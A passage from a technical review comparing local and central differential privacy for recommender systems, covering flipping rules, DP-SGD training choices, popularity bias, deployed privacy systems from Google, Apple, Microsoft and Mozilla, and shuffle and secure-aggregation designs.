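| Also flip one sampled non-interaction per interaction | 58 and 53 | 7 and 7 | 3.4 on MovieLens, 6.3 on Yelp |
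| Flip the whole catalogue | 58 and 1,495 | 7 and 3,392 | 0.1 |

Under the first rule, every reported film is one the user watched, so no finite epsilon holds, as with the asymmetric flips of Gao and colleagues. Allowing a nonzero delta would help only if delta were at least 0.5, which would make the guarantee meaningless. Even at a stated epsilon of zero, the server would receive half of the user's films, with no false ones to hide them.

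The third rule would give the stated protection but is hard to reconcile with the results. On Yelp at an epsilon of 0.1, an average business would receive only one more report than a business nobody had visited, with a standard deviation of about 50 from random variation. Yet BPR with LDP scored about 0.22 on Yelp at low epsilons for users who prefer unpopular businesses, which a model could hardly do with such noisy data. The flipping rule in the authors' released code is worth checking before using the LDP results.

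Earlier work recognised the need to flip non-interactions and the error this adds. In *Towards a More Reliable Privacy-preserving Recommender System* (2017), devices use randomised response to send gradients for some unrated items too, so the server cannot tell exactly which items a user rated. The survey *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (2020) warns that applying ordinary randomised response to every value gives unacceptable errors when there are many items and training takes many rounds.

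*Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy to Improve the Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Recommendations* (2026) describes a newer method that adds noise only to the interactions that most strongly suggest a sensitive attribute, such as a user's gender. It keeps each of these interactions with the same probability as randomised response, and otherwise replaces it with another item. The recommender uses the rest of the profile's interactions unchanged, so epsilon does not cover them. Results from this method would not show how much protecting a whole profile, or even each individual interaction, reduces accuracy.

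### Why the order seems to reverse

If the local method used either of the first two rules, the reversal at small epsilons would be almost inevitable. Under those rules, as the stated epsilon approaches zero, the recommender still trains on half of the true interactions, with at most an equal number of false ones. DP-SGD's noise, however, has to grow without limit, so its accuracy must eventually fall below LDP's, regardless of which method is more accurate at equal protection.

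Under the second rule, LDP's actual epsilon could not fall below about 3.3 on MovieLens or 6.2 on Yelp, however small the stated value, so the experiment would contain no LDP results with strong privacy. A fairer comparison on MovieLens would set LDP at a stated epsilon of 0.1 against DP-SGD at 3.4, which is in the range where Parsarad and Wagner found DP-SGD's best trade-offs.

NCF does not fit the claimed reversal either, since its accuracy with DP-SGD was similar at an epsilon of 0.1 and at larger values.

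Even under the third rule, a reversal would be a weakness of DP-SGD rather than of central privacy. A trusted operator can always collect the true histories, flip the bits itself and train on the result, which gives the same accuracy and epsilon as LDP. The best central method is therefore never less accurate than LDP for the same privacy unit and epsilon, and the counting formulas suggest that its advantage grows as epsilon shrinks.

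A comparison outside recommender systems fits this expectation. *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (2026) tested both kinds of noise on a statistical model of survival times. Central noise gave better results under nearly all conditions. The gap was especially large for a dataset with 17 variables, because the local method had to divide epsilon among them.

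The DP-SGD epsilons also mean different things for different models. A VAE normally treats a user's whole row as one training example, so DP-SGD's per-example clipping protects everything in that row. If Parsarad and Wagner trained their VAE this way, its DP-SGD guarantee is user-level, while the local guarantee covers at most one interaction. LDP's better result with the VAE on MovieLens would then come from comparing its weak guarantee with DP-SGD's much stronger one.

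Parsarad and Wagner attribute the VAE's poor results on Yelp mainly to sparse data, but the small number of training updates could also explain them. With DP-SGD, the batch size was 10,000, but the dataset has only 9,872 users. If each example is one user, every batch included everyone, and random sampling added no privacy. Training stopped after 11 passes, which would mean only 11 updates. The non-private version, with batches of 5,000 and 14 passes, would have made about 28.

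The other three models differed greatly in how long they trained. With DP-SGD, NCF stopped after an average of 18 passes on MovieLens and 8 on Yelp, while BPR and SVD ran for the maximum of 400. Epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so for the same epsilon and sampling rate, BPR and SVD needed about 4.7 times as much noise per step as NCF on MovieLens and 7.1 times as much on Yelp. NCF's good results may therefore be due as much to its short training as to its design.

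BPR and SVD had also not finished training, since they reached the limit without triggering early stopping. Without privacy, they stopped after 21 to 48 passes. All three models used batches of 256. Larger batches might have helped, as they did for the ad models of Denison and colleagues.

Parsarad and Wagner do not report their delta, and their epsilon values exclude the privacy loss from tuning. Their warning that the two kinds of epsilon may not be comparable therefore applies to their main recommendation too. The experiment shows that NCF can keep most of its measured accuracy under DP-SGD, but does not establish which method is more accurate when both give equal privacy protection.

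### An older comparison that favoured noise on the input

*A differential privacy framework for matrix factorization recommender systems* (Friedman, Berkovsky and Kaafar, 2016) compares three places to add noise when predicting star ratings. In the first, the operator adds Laplace noise to each rating once and then trains normally. The second adds noise during gradient descent, and the third adds it to the embeddings after each step of alternating least squares. All three rely on a trusted operator, but the first is close to LDP because a user's device could add that noise instead.

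The experiments tested two levels of protection. The weaker one hides only the value of a rating, so an observer may still learn that the user rated the film. The stronger one also hides whether the rating exists. Both protect a single rating rather than all of a user's ratings.

The table shows the epsilon each method needed to match the accuracy of a simple non-private prediction based on the film's average rating and the user's tendency to rate high or low. A lower epsilon is better.

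| Data | What epsilon hides | Noise on ratings | Noise in gradient descent | Noise in least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Value | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| MovieLens 1M | Value | 2.7 | 8 | 8 |
| MovieLens 10M | Value | 2.1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Netflix | Value | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| MovieLens 100K | Value and existence | 12.5 | 60 | 20 |
| MovieLens 1M | Value and existence | 5.3 | 7 | 8 |
| MovieLens 10M | Value and existence | Not run | 5 | 6 |
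| Netflix | Value and existence | Not run | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Adding noise to the ratings did better in every comparison in the table, but the gradient method that hides only values is very different from DP-SGD. It adds separate noise to the prediction error of every rating on each of five passes through the data, while DP-SGD adds noise only once per batch.

Older privacy accounting made the gradient method even worse. Friedman and colleagues gave each of the five passes a fifth of the epsilon, which makes each draw of noise five times as large as a single draw added to the rating. Averaging five draws reduces the noise by a factor of √5, so the gradient method has about 2.2 times as much noise as adding it once to the rating. This is close to the results in the table, where the gradient method needed an epsilon 1.9 to 4 times as large to hide values. With Gaussian noise and modern accounting,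 each draw would need to be only √5 times as large, and averaging would cancel the increase.

Random sampling of ratings can reduce the total privacy loss from many small steps, but early papers sometimes overstated the reduction. *Differentially Private Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2017) allows each of K steps an epsilon of ε/(Kγ), where ε is the total and γ is the share of the data sampled at each step. With 100 steps, a 1% sample and a total epsilon of 1, each step gets an epsilon of 1. The sampling formula for DP-SGD given earlier reduces that to 0.017 per step, so 100 steps add up to 1.7 rather than 1.

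To hide whether ratings exist, the rating method must add noise to every empty cell and then set small values to zero. On MovieLens 1M at an epsilon of 5.3, this creates about 2.5 million false ratings, compared with about 900,000 real ones in the training data. Netflix has 8.5 billion cells. The method needed too much time and memory for Friedman and colleagues to run it on either of the two largest datasets, where central noise should have the greatest advantage.

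The version of gradient descent that hides whether a rating exists adds noise once per embedding on each pass. On MovieLens 1M, this reduced the rating method's advantage from a factor of 3 to 1.3. But the stated epsilon may be too low, because the noise covers only a rating's direct effect on its user and film embeddings. Later updates in the same pass can spread that effect to other embeddings before the algorithm adds noise.

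At smaller epsilons, the order reversed, and adding noise during training did slightly better than adding it to the ratings. On MovieLens 10M, both such methods needed an epsilon of 0.6 for rating values to match the accuracy of predicting each film's average rating, compared with 0.7 for noise on the ratings. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the limits they placed on the length of the embeddings. Parsarad and Wagner report the opposite reversal, so the two studies do not support a general rule about small epsilons.

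Simpler methods were more accurate than all three at small epsilons. On MovieLens 1M, a prediction from noisy film and user averages needed an epsilon of about 0.2 to match the accuracy of predicting each film's average rating, while matrix factorisation needed 0.8 or 0.9. A method based on similarities between films was also more accurate than matrix factorisation when privacy was strict.

Later research greatly improved central training. On MovieLens 10M, the private alternating least squares method of Chien and colleagues reached an RMSE of 0.873 at a user-level epsilon of 5. The simple prediction in the table has almost the same RMSE, 0.874, and adding noise to the ratings matched it at an epsilon of 2.1, which protects only the value of one rating. For a user with 140 ratings, that could add up to an epsilon of 294. The test splits differ, and Chien and colleagues add no noise to the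 user embeddings, but the gap in protection is still so large that the 2016 ranking is of little use for judging today's best central methods.

### Popular items and niche users

Müllner and colleagues found that LDP increased popularity bias, while Parsarad and Wagner found hardly any change. Both studies used popularity lift, which measures how much more popular the recommended items are than those in users' own profiles. In Parsarad and Wagner's study, DP-SGD at small epsilons often made the lift negative, meaning that the recommended items were less popular than those in users' profiles.

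A negative lift can come from random recommendations, so it does not necessarily mean better recommendations for people with unusual tastes. In the MovieLens data of Müllner and colleagues, the average film appears in 2.7% of profiles. Popular films fill more places in profiles, so the average film within a user's profile appears in 12.7% of all profiles. Random recommendations would therefore have a lift of about −79%. DP-SGD noise moves the rankings toward random as it overwhelms the embeddings.

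Parsarad and Wagner describe the apparent gain in fairness as an indirect result of lower accuracy. When they measured NDCG separately for the most popular fifth of items and for the rest, the scores for less popular items were low and hardly changed with epsilon under either method. Extra exposure for these items did not make recommendations of them more accurate. Almost all the accuracy lost to noise came from popular items.

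By contrast, NCF with DP-SGD recommended a smaller part of the catalogue and had a higher popularity lift than without privacy. On Yelp, the types of business it recommended also differed far more from users' histories than those of any other model. Parsarad and Wagner suggest that NCF achieves a high NDCG by strongly favouring popular items.

If so, a much simpler private method might come close. A trusted operator can publish every film's viewer count with a standard error of about 14 at an interaction-level epsilon of 0.1. That epsilon covers the whole list, because one interaction changes only one count. The average film has 205 viewers in the training data, so the list would rank popular films almost perfectly. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell from NCF's 0.6 at the same epsilon how much the model learned about individual tastes.

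The flipping rule may explain the disagreement about LDP. If devices flip only interactions, a film with 1,000 viewers stays about 100 times as popular as one with ten, because both lose the same share of their viewers. If devices also flip one sampled non-interaction per interaction, each film in Parsarad and Wagner's data gains nearly 100 false viewers at a stated epsilon of 0.1, and the ratio falls to about six to one. A model can then hardly tell the less popular films apart. The stable popularity bias in the newer study is therefore consistent with flipping only interactions, but does not prove that the study used this rule.

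Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies tested a VAE on MovieLens. In the tests by Müllner and colleagues, an epsilon of 1 raised the VAE's popularity lift from 62% to 100% for the fifth of users with the fewest popular films in their profiles, and from 49% to 62% for the fifth with the most.

The studies also define user groups differently. Parsarad and Wagner call users niche if less than half of their items are popular, blockbuster if more than 85% are, and diverse otherwise. Niche users had the lowest NDCG for every model and dataset. For NCF with DP-SGD, they scored about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, compared with up to 0.7 for diverse users. Larger epsilons, which mean less noise, improved overall accuracy, but in some cases niche users then had a popularity lift above 2.5 with DP-SGD, so their recommendations were more than 3.5 times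 as popular as the items in their profiles.

### What a fair comparison would fix

The two methods can be compared at equal resistance to attack instead of equal epsilon. *Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for neural networks outside recommender systems. Local and central noise gave similar trade-offs between privacy and accuracy, and the risk of membership inference was similar with a large local epsilon and a small central one.

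This does not make a large local epsilon safe against the operator. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) explains that a realistic attacker usually does worse than epsilon allows because they do not know which other records are in the dataset. If the dataset has only one record, this protection disappears and the guarantee is the same as LDP. An operator who reads a device's report is in that position, while someone who sees only the finished model has to separate one user from thousands.

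The comparison therefore needs at least one attack that tries to detect a user's interactions from the finished model, under both methods, and another that tries to recover them from the LDP reports. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (2021) argues that typical membership inference attacks do not suit local privacy, because the guarantee concerns what a single report reveals about the true value. It also shows that ADePT, a published method for making text private, leaks more than its guarantee allows. Researchers should therefore check that the device's randomiser meets its guarantee before measuring accuracy.

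Both methods must also protect the same unit, either a single interaction or all of a user's data. For interaction-level privacy, the local method has to apply its random flipping to every item in the catalogue, and DP-SGD's guarantee has to cover an interaction together with the negatives that training draws for it. *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (2023) includes the sampled negatives in its private dataset, but its guarantee covers only one example at a time. For user-level privacy, DP-SGD should clip each user's total gradient, and the local epsilon should cover the user's whole profile over all rounds of reporting.

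The choice of algorithm matters as much as the privacy unit. The local method should correct for the random flips in the data when estimating item similarities, and rank items on the device when possible. The central methods should include noisy summaries as well as DP-SGD, since Krichene and colleagues found that summaries worked much better on MovieLens 20M. Testing each recommender with both local and central privacy would still be useful, but it wouldn't by itself show which approach can achieve the best accuracy.

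Researchers would need to set aside public data for tuning or count the tuning in epsilon, and to report delta and how they formed batches. They should rank the full catalogue, include a private popularity list as a baseline, and report results separately for niche users and unpopular items. Datasets of several sizes would be especially informative because, in theory, LDP needs many more users as the catalogue grows. Running each setting at least ten times would narrow the 95% confidence intervals, which extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean with two runs and about 2.3 with ten.

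## Deployed systems and designs that combine the two

Technology companies have used local noise on hundreds of millions of devices, mostly to count things such as how often people use each emoji. Google uses central noise to train the models behind its phone keyboard. Both kinds of noise are much rarer in deployed recommenders. The clearest public example with local noise is Firefox's story recommendations, and no company appears to have publicly described a production recommender trained with DP-SGD.

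### Counting with local noise

Google used RAPPOR, the two-stage method described earlier, to learn which homepages malicious software was setting in Chrome. Erlingsson and colleagues describe daily collection from about 14 million users who had opted in. Each report had an epsilon of 0.53, and their formula limits the total to 2.04 no matter how many times a user reports an unchanged homepage. The analysis found 31 unexpected domains. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses passed the statistical test, but those that did accounted for about 85% of the total.

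Erlingsson and colleagues estimate that RAPPOR could detect a domain used by more than 14,000 of these clients. This would require more than one report per client. With a single report each, the standard error would be about 20,800 clients, according to the formula that reproduces the standard errors in their other experiments. Many reports from each client would average out the second stage of noise and lower the standard error to about 5,100. Even with 14 million users, an item with a few thousand viewers would be hard to detect at these settings.

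Apple uses local differential privacy to count popular emojis, new words and websites that drain batteries. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* reports that the system covers hundreds of millions of users and protects single events, such as typing one emoji. At Apple's epsilon of 4 for emojis, the standard error of one emoji's count would be about 4,300 with 100 million reports, so an emoji in 0.01% of them (10,000 reports) would be distinguishable from the noise. Apple uses the counts to improve the keyboard's emoji suggestions, which is closer to compiling a popularity list than to personal recommendation.

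Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined Apple's code and configuration files to find the total epsilon. They counted an epsilon of 1 or 2 per record, but the settings allowed up to 16 a day across four uses. The daily limit was 6 on Macs, because one of these uses did not yet work there, and 14 on iOS 10.1.1. The allowance renewed daily and unused epsilon carried over, so 16 a day could add up to 5,840 in a year. A test version of iOS 11 raised the daily limit by at least 29. The total for new words may be higher, because Apple's report files list an epsilon of 4 where Tang and colleagues counted 2.

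Apple later published its limits in *Differential Privacy*, which lists an epsilon of 4 for most features and 2 for health data types, with one or two contributions a day for each feature. If each epsilon covers one contribution, the six features with published limits add up to an epsilon of 38 a day. Apple deletes the reports within 18 months, but this does not undo the privacy loss from sending them.

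Apple's two documents give different probabilities that the device flips a bit. *Differential Privacy* gives 1/(1 + e^ε), or 1.8% at an epsilon of 4. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), or 11.9% at the same epsilon. Changing the emoji changes two bits, so the first formula would result in an actual epsilon of 8, and only the second results in the stated 4.

Apple also removes identifiers and separates the records for different uses, which makes it harder to combine one person's reports. But users have to trust Apple to do this, and LDP is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. In a later account of its AI features, Apple describes using noisy polling to find popular prompts for custom emojis. It says hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it, but doesn't give the epsilon.

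Microsoft collects the time people spend in each app from millions of Windows devices. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* describes a way to do this in which each device stores one noisy bit per level of use. In the simplest setting, each device picks a random threshold between 0 and 24 hours. It stores one noisy bit for days when use is below the threshold and another for days when use is above it, then sends the bit that matches each day's use. With 3 million users and an epsilon of 1 for each stored bit, the error in average daily use is at most 147 seconds with 95% probability.

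Microsoft tested repeated collection by applying the method to 31 days of records from 3 million people. For each of two apps, more than 2 million people stayed at one level all month, so their devices would have sent the same stored bit every day. Between 1% and 5% of users switched levels in a pattern that at most one other person shared. The noise still hides what these users were doing, but the pattern could help someone recognise them. Randomly flipping 10% of the stored bits before sending them makes the day of a switch less certain and raises the error by 25%. Viewing histories change whenever someone watches something new, so a recommender would probably have far more users with unusual patterns.

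### Firefox's story recommendations

Firefox recommends articles on its new tab page. Mozilla's *Control Firefox New Tab personalization* describes an experimental feature, initially for users in the United States, that learns their interests from how they use these articles. The browser reduces the interests to a coarse summary, adds noise and sends the result to Mozilla's server to request suitable articles. The request passes through a relay that hides the user's IP address.

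Mozilla's *Add noise to ohttp merino request, ctr support for inferred newtab personalization* includes test output with eight short strings of noisy bits. A comment in the Mozilla source code describes unary encoding with randomised response, the method explained earlier for questions with several possible answers. Mozilla's *[meta] newtab Inferred personalization* marks the wider feature as completed for Firefox 150.

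A short summary makes local noise more practical because the device divides epsilon among fewer values. Suppose a device divides a total epsilon of 10 among eight interests and encodes each in unary. Each bit would stay correct 65% of the time, compared with 50.08% when the device divides the same epsilon among 3,258 films. But the server still has to choose stories from one user's noisy summary, and adding more users doesn't make that summary more accurate.

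Mozilla promises a mathematical guarantee that nobody can learn a user's interests from the data it receives. Differential privacy only limits how much anyone can learn, and these documents do not give the epsilon that sets this limit. They also do not report how much the noise affects the recommendations, or whether the browser reuses a noisy summary for later requests.

Brave, the browser company where Minto and colleagues designed their federated recommender, also uses randomised response in its products. But Brave's *Randomized Response for Private Advertising Analytics* describes advertising reports and forecasts, not personalisation.

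### Keyboard models with central noise

Google's keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word as people type. It uses federated learning, in which phones train on their own data and send model updates to a server. The server combines the updates with noise using DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD whose guarantee does not depend on random batches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report more than twenty deployed models with a privacy measure called ρ between 0.2 and 2. The standard conversion is

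> ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, this gives epsilons from about 4.5 to 15.6. The guarantee covers everything a device contributes to one model, so it is much stronger than a guarantee with the same epsilon that covers only a single emoji.

| System | Task | What epsilon covers | Epsilon | When the loss grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with RAPPOR | Counting homepages | One homepage setting | 0.53 per report, at most 2.04 in total | When the homepage changes |
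| Apple, macOS 10.12.3 | Counting emojis, words and searches | One record | 1 or 2, up to 6 a day | Daily |
| Apple, iOS 11 | Counting emojis, words, websites and health data types | One contribution | 2 or 4, up to 38 a day | Daily |
| Windows telemetry | Average time in an app | One stored answer | 0.1 to 10 in tests | When use reaches a new level |
| Firefox New Tab | Recommending stories | A summary of interests | Not published | Not published |
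| Gboard | Predicting the next word | All data from one device | About 4.5 to 15.6 per model | With each new model |

Companies choose epsilon partly to keep the results useful. Apple says it aims to keep epsilon small while still collecting enough data to improve each feature. Companies that use local differential privacy seldom report how much accuracy they lose, and they would have difficulty measuring it because they never collect the true data for comparison.

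### Mixing reports before the server sees them

The shuffle model needs less noise than LDP without giving the server anyone's true data. Devices still add noise locally, but a separate service, the shuffler, removes identifiers and mixes the reports before passing them to the server. The server doesn't know who sent which report, so the noise from other users helps hide each person's answer. Researchers call this effect amplification.

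The effect is easy to calculate for one bit per user, because mixed bits reveal only their total. The total has a standard deviation of √(npq), and changing one user's true bit moves its average by p − q. The other users' flips therefore act roughly like Gaussian noise with a noise multiplier of

> √(npq) / (p − q) = √n / (e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2))

For one film and the 6,038 users in the filtered MovieLens data, a local epsilon of 1 gives a noise multiplier of about 75. The central epsilon is then about 0.05 at a delta of 10⁻⁶.

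Because shuffling strengthens privacy, devices can add less noise. With a local epsilon of 5, a direct calculation gives a central epsilon of about 0.9, and the film's count has a standard error of 6.4 viewers. Without a shuffler, devices would need a local epsilon of 0.9 to give the same protection, and the standard error would be about 84. A trusted operator could reach a standard error of 1.6.

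This calculation does not apply to a whole flipped viewing history. A row of 3,258 bits can identify its owner even after shuffling, as in the earlier example of a well-informed thief. Devices could send each bit as a separate anonymous message, but the server would then get only each film's total, not which films share an audience.

Minto and colleagues avoid this problem by sending separate gradient entries, which the server only has to sum. Their proxy acts as a shuffler, mixing about 7.5 million reports per round from 75,040 users with 100 reports each. If changing a user's history could change all 100 of that user's reports, the formula gives a noise multiplier of about 8.5 per round. Over 20 rounds, the central epsilon is about 2.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁶, compared with a local epsilon of 5,000.

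Minto and colleagues do not calculate a central epsilon. This rough estimate, which assumes that the proxy mixes each complete round, suggests that their system could give meaningful user-level protection against a server that cannot link the reports. The system's accuracy would still be low for that level of protection, since private alternating least squares lost a much smaller share of its accuracy at an epsilon of 1, although on a different measure.

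Users have to trust the shuffler not to tell the server who sent each report. Apple shuffles its records too, but on its own servers, so the shuffling does not lower the epsilon against Apple. Each user's privacy also depends on the noise other users add. If an attacker controls half the accounts and knows what they sent, the noise multiplier for everyone else falls by 29%.

### Letting the server see only a noisy sum

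Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, then one device adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

The exact sum could still reveal something about one person, so each device adds part of the noise. If the sum needs Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, each of n devices adds noise with standard deviation σC/√n. With 10,000 devices, the standard deviation of each device's noise is 1% of what the sum needs. That little noise would hardly protect an update by itself, but the server sees only the sum.

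This design can be as accurate as central noise, apart from small rounding errors, and the operator does not receive true histories. Users have to trust the cryptography, the software on their devices and enough of the other participants. If a quarter of the devices leave out their noise, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by 13%. Fake users are also harder to control because the server cannot see individual updates and so cannot clip them. Devices therefore need a way to prove that their updates are within the clipping limit.

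Google trained two of the Gboard models with both secure aggregation and central noise. Firefox uses a related approach for some usage statistics, such as how many people visit a page with a known fault. Mozilla's *Data Collection* says that ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, operates Firefox's node for this system. Users have to trust the separate operators not to combine what they receive.

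Private alternating least squares would suit secure aggregation because the server can compute the film embeddings from sums over users alone. Devices could keep the true histories, compute the user embeddings themselves and send their masked contributions. To hide which films a user has rated, each device would have to send values for every film. With 1,000 films and 32 numbers per embedding, each device would send 560 values per film, or 560,000 in total, which is about 2.2 megabytes per round. The best private models in the earlier experiments needed at most three rounds.

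*BLENDER*, by Avent, Korolova and colleagues, describes a hybrid design in which some users choose to trust the operator and the rest use LDP. Combining data from the two groups gave much more useful estimates of popular web searches than related work. A recommender could use the same approach to estimate popular items, but this test does not show how well it would personalise recommendations.

### A live federated recommender

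In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a federated film recommender with 22 people over 53 days and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Each device trained a BPR model on its user's viewing history. The system clipped the model updates, added Gaussian noise with a stated epsilon of 2, and averaged the updates. Users could choose between ordinary personalised recommendations and a more varied list, or turn off shared training.

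Users clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones, and gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.93 out of 5. These results show that people found the system usable. Slokom and Bellogin did not test a version without noise, so we can't tell how much the noise reduced accuracy. They also do not report the delta, the privacy unit or the number of training rounds, so the epsilon of 2 is hard to interpret.

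With so few users, the shared model probably didn't learn much if the epsilon covers each person's whole history. If the model has eight numbers per title and the combined update has a noise multiplier of 1, the noise would have a typical length of 265 times the clipping norm, while the 22 updates could add up to at most 22 times that norm. The recommendations may have worked mainly because each device also learned from its own user's true history.
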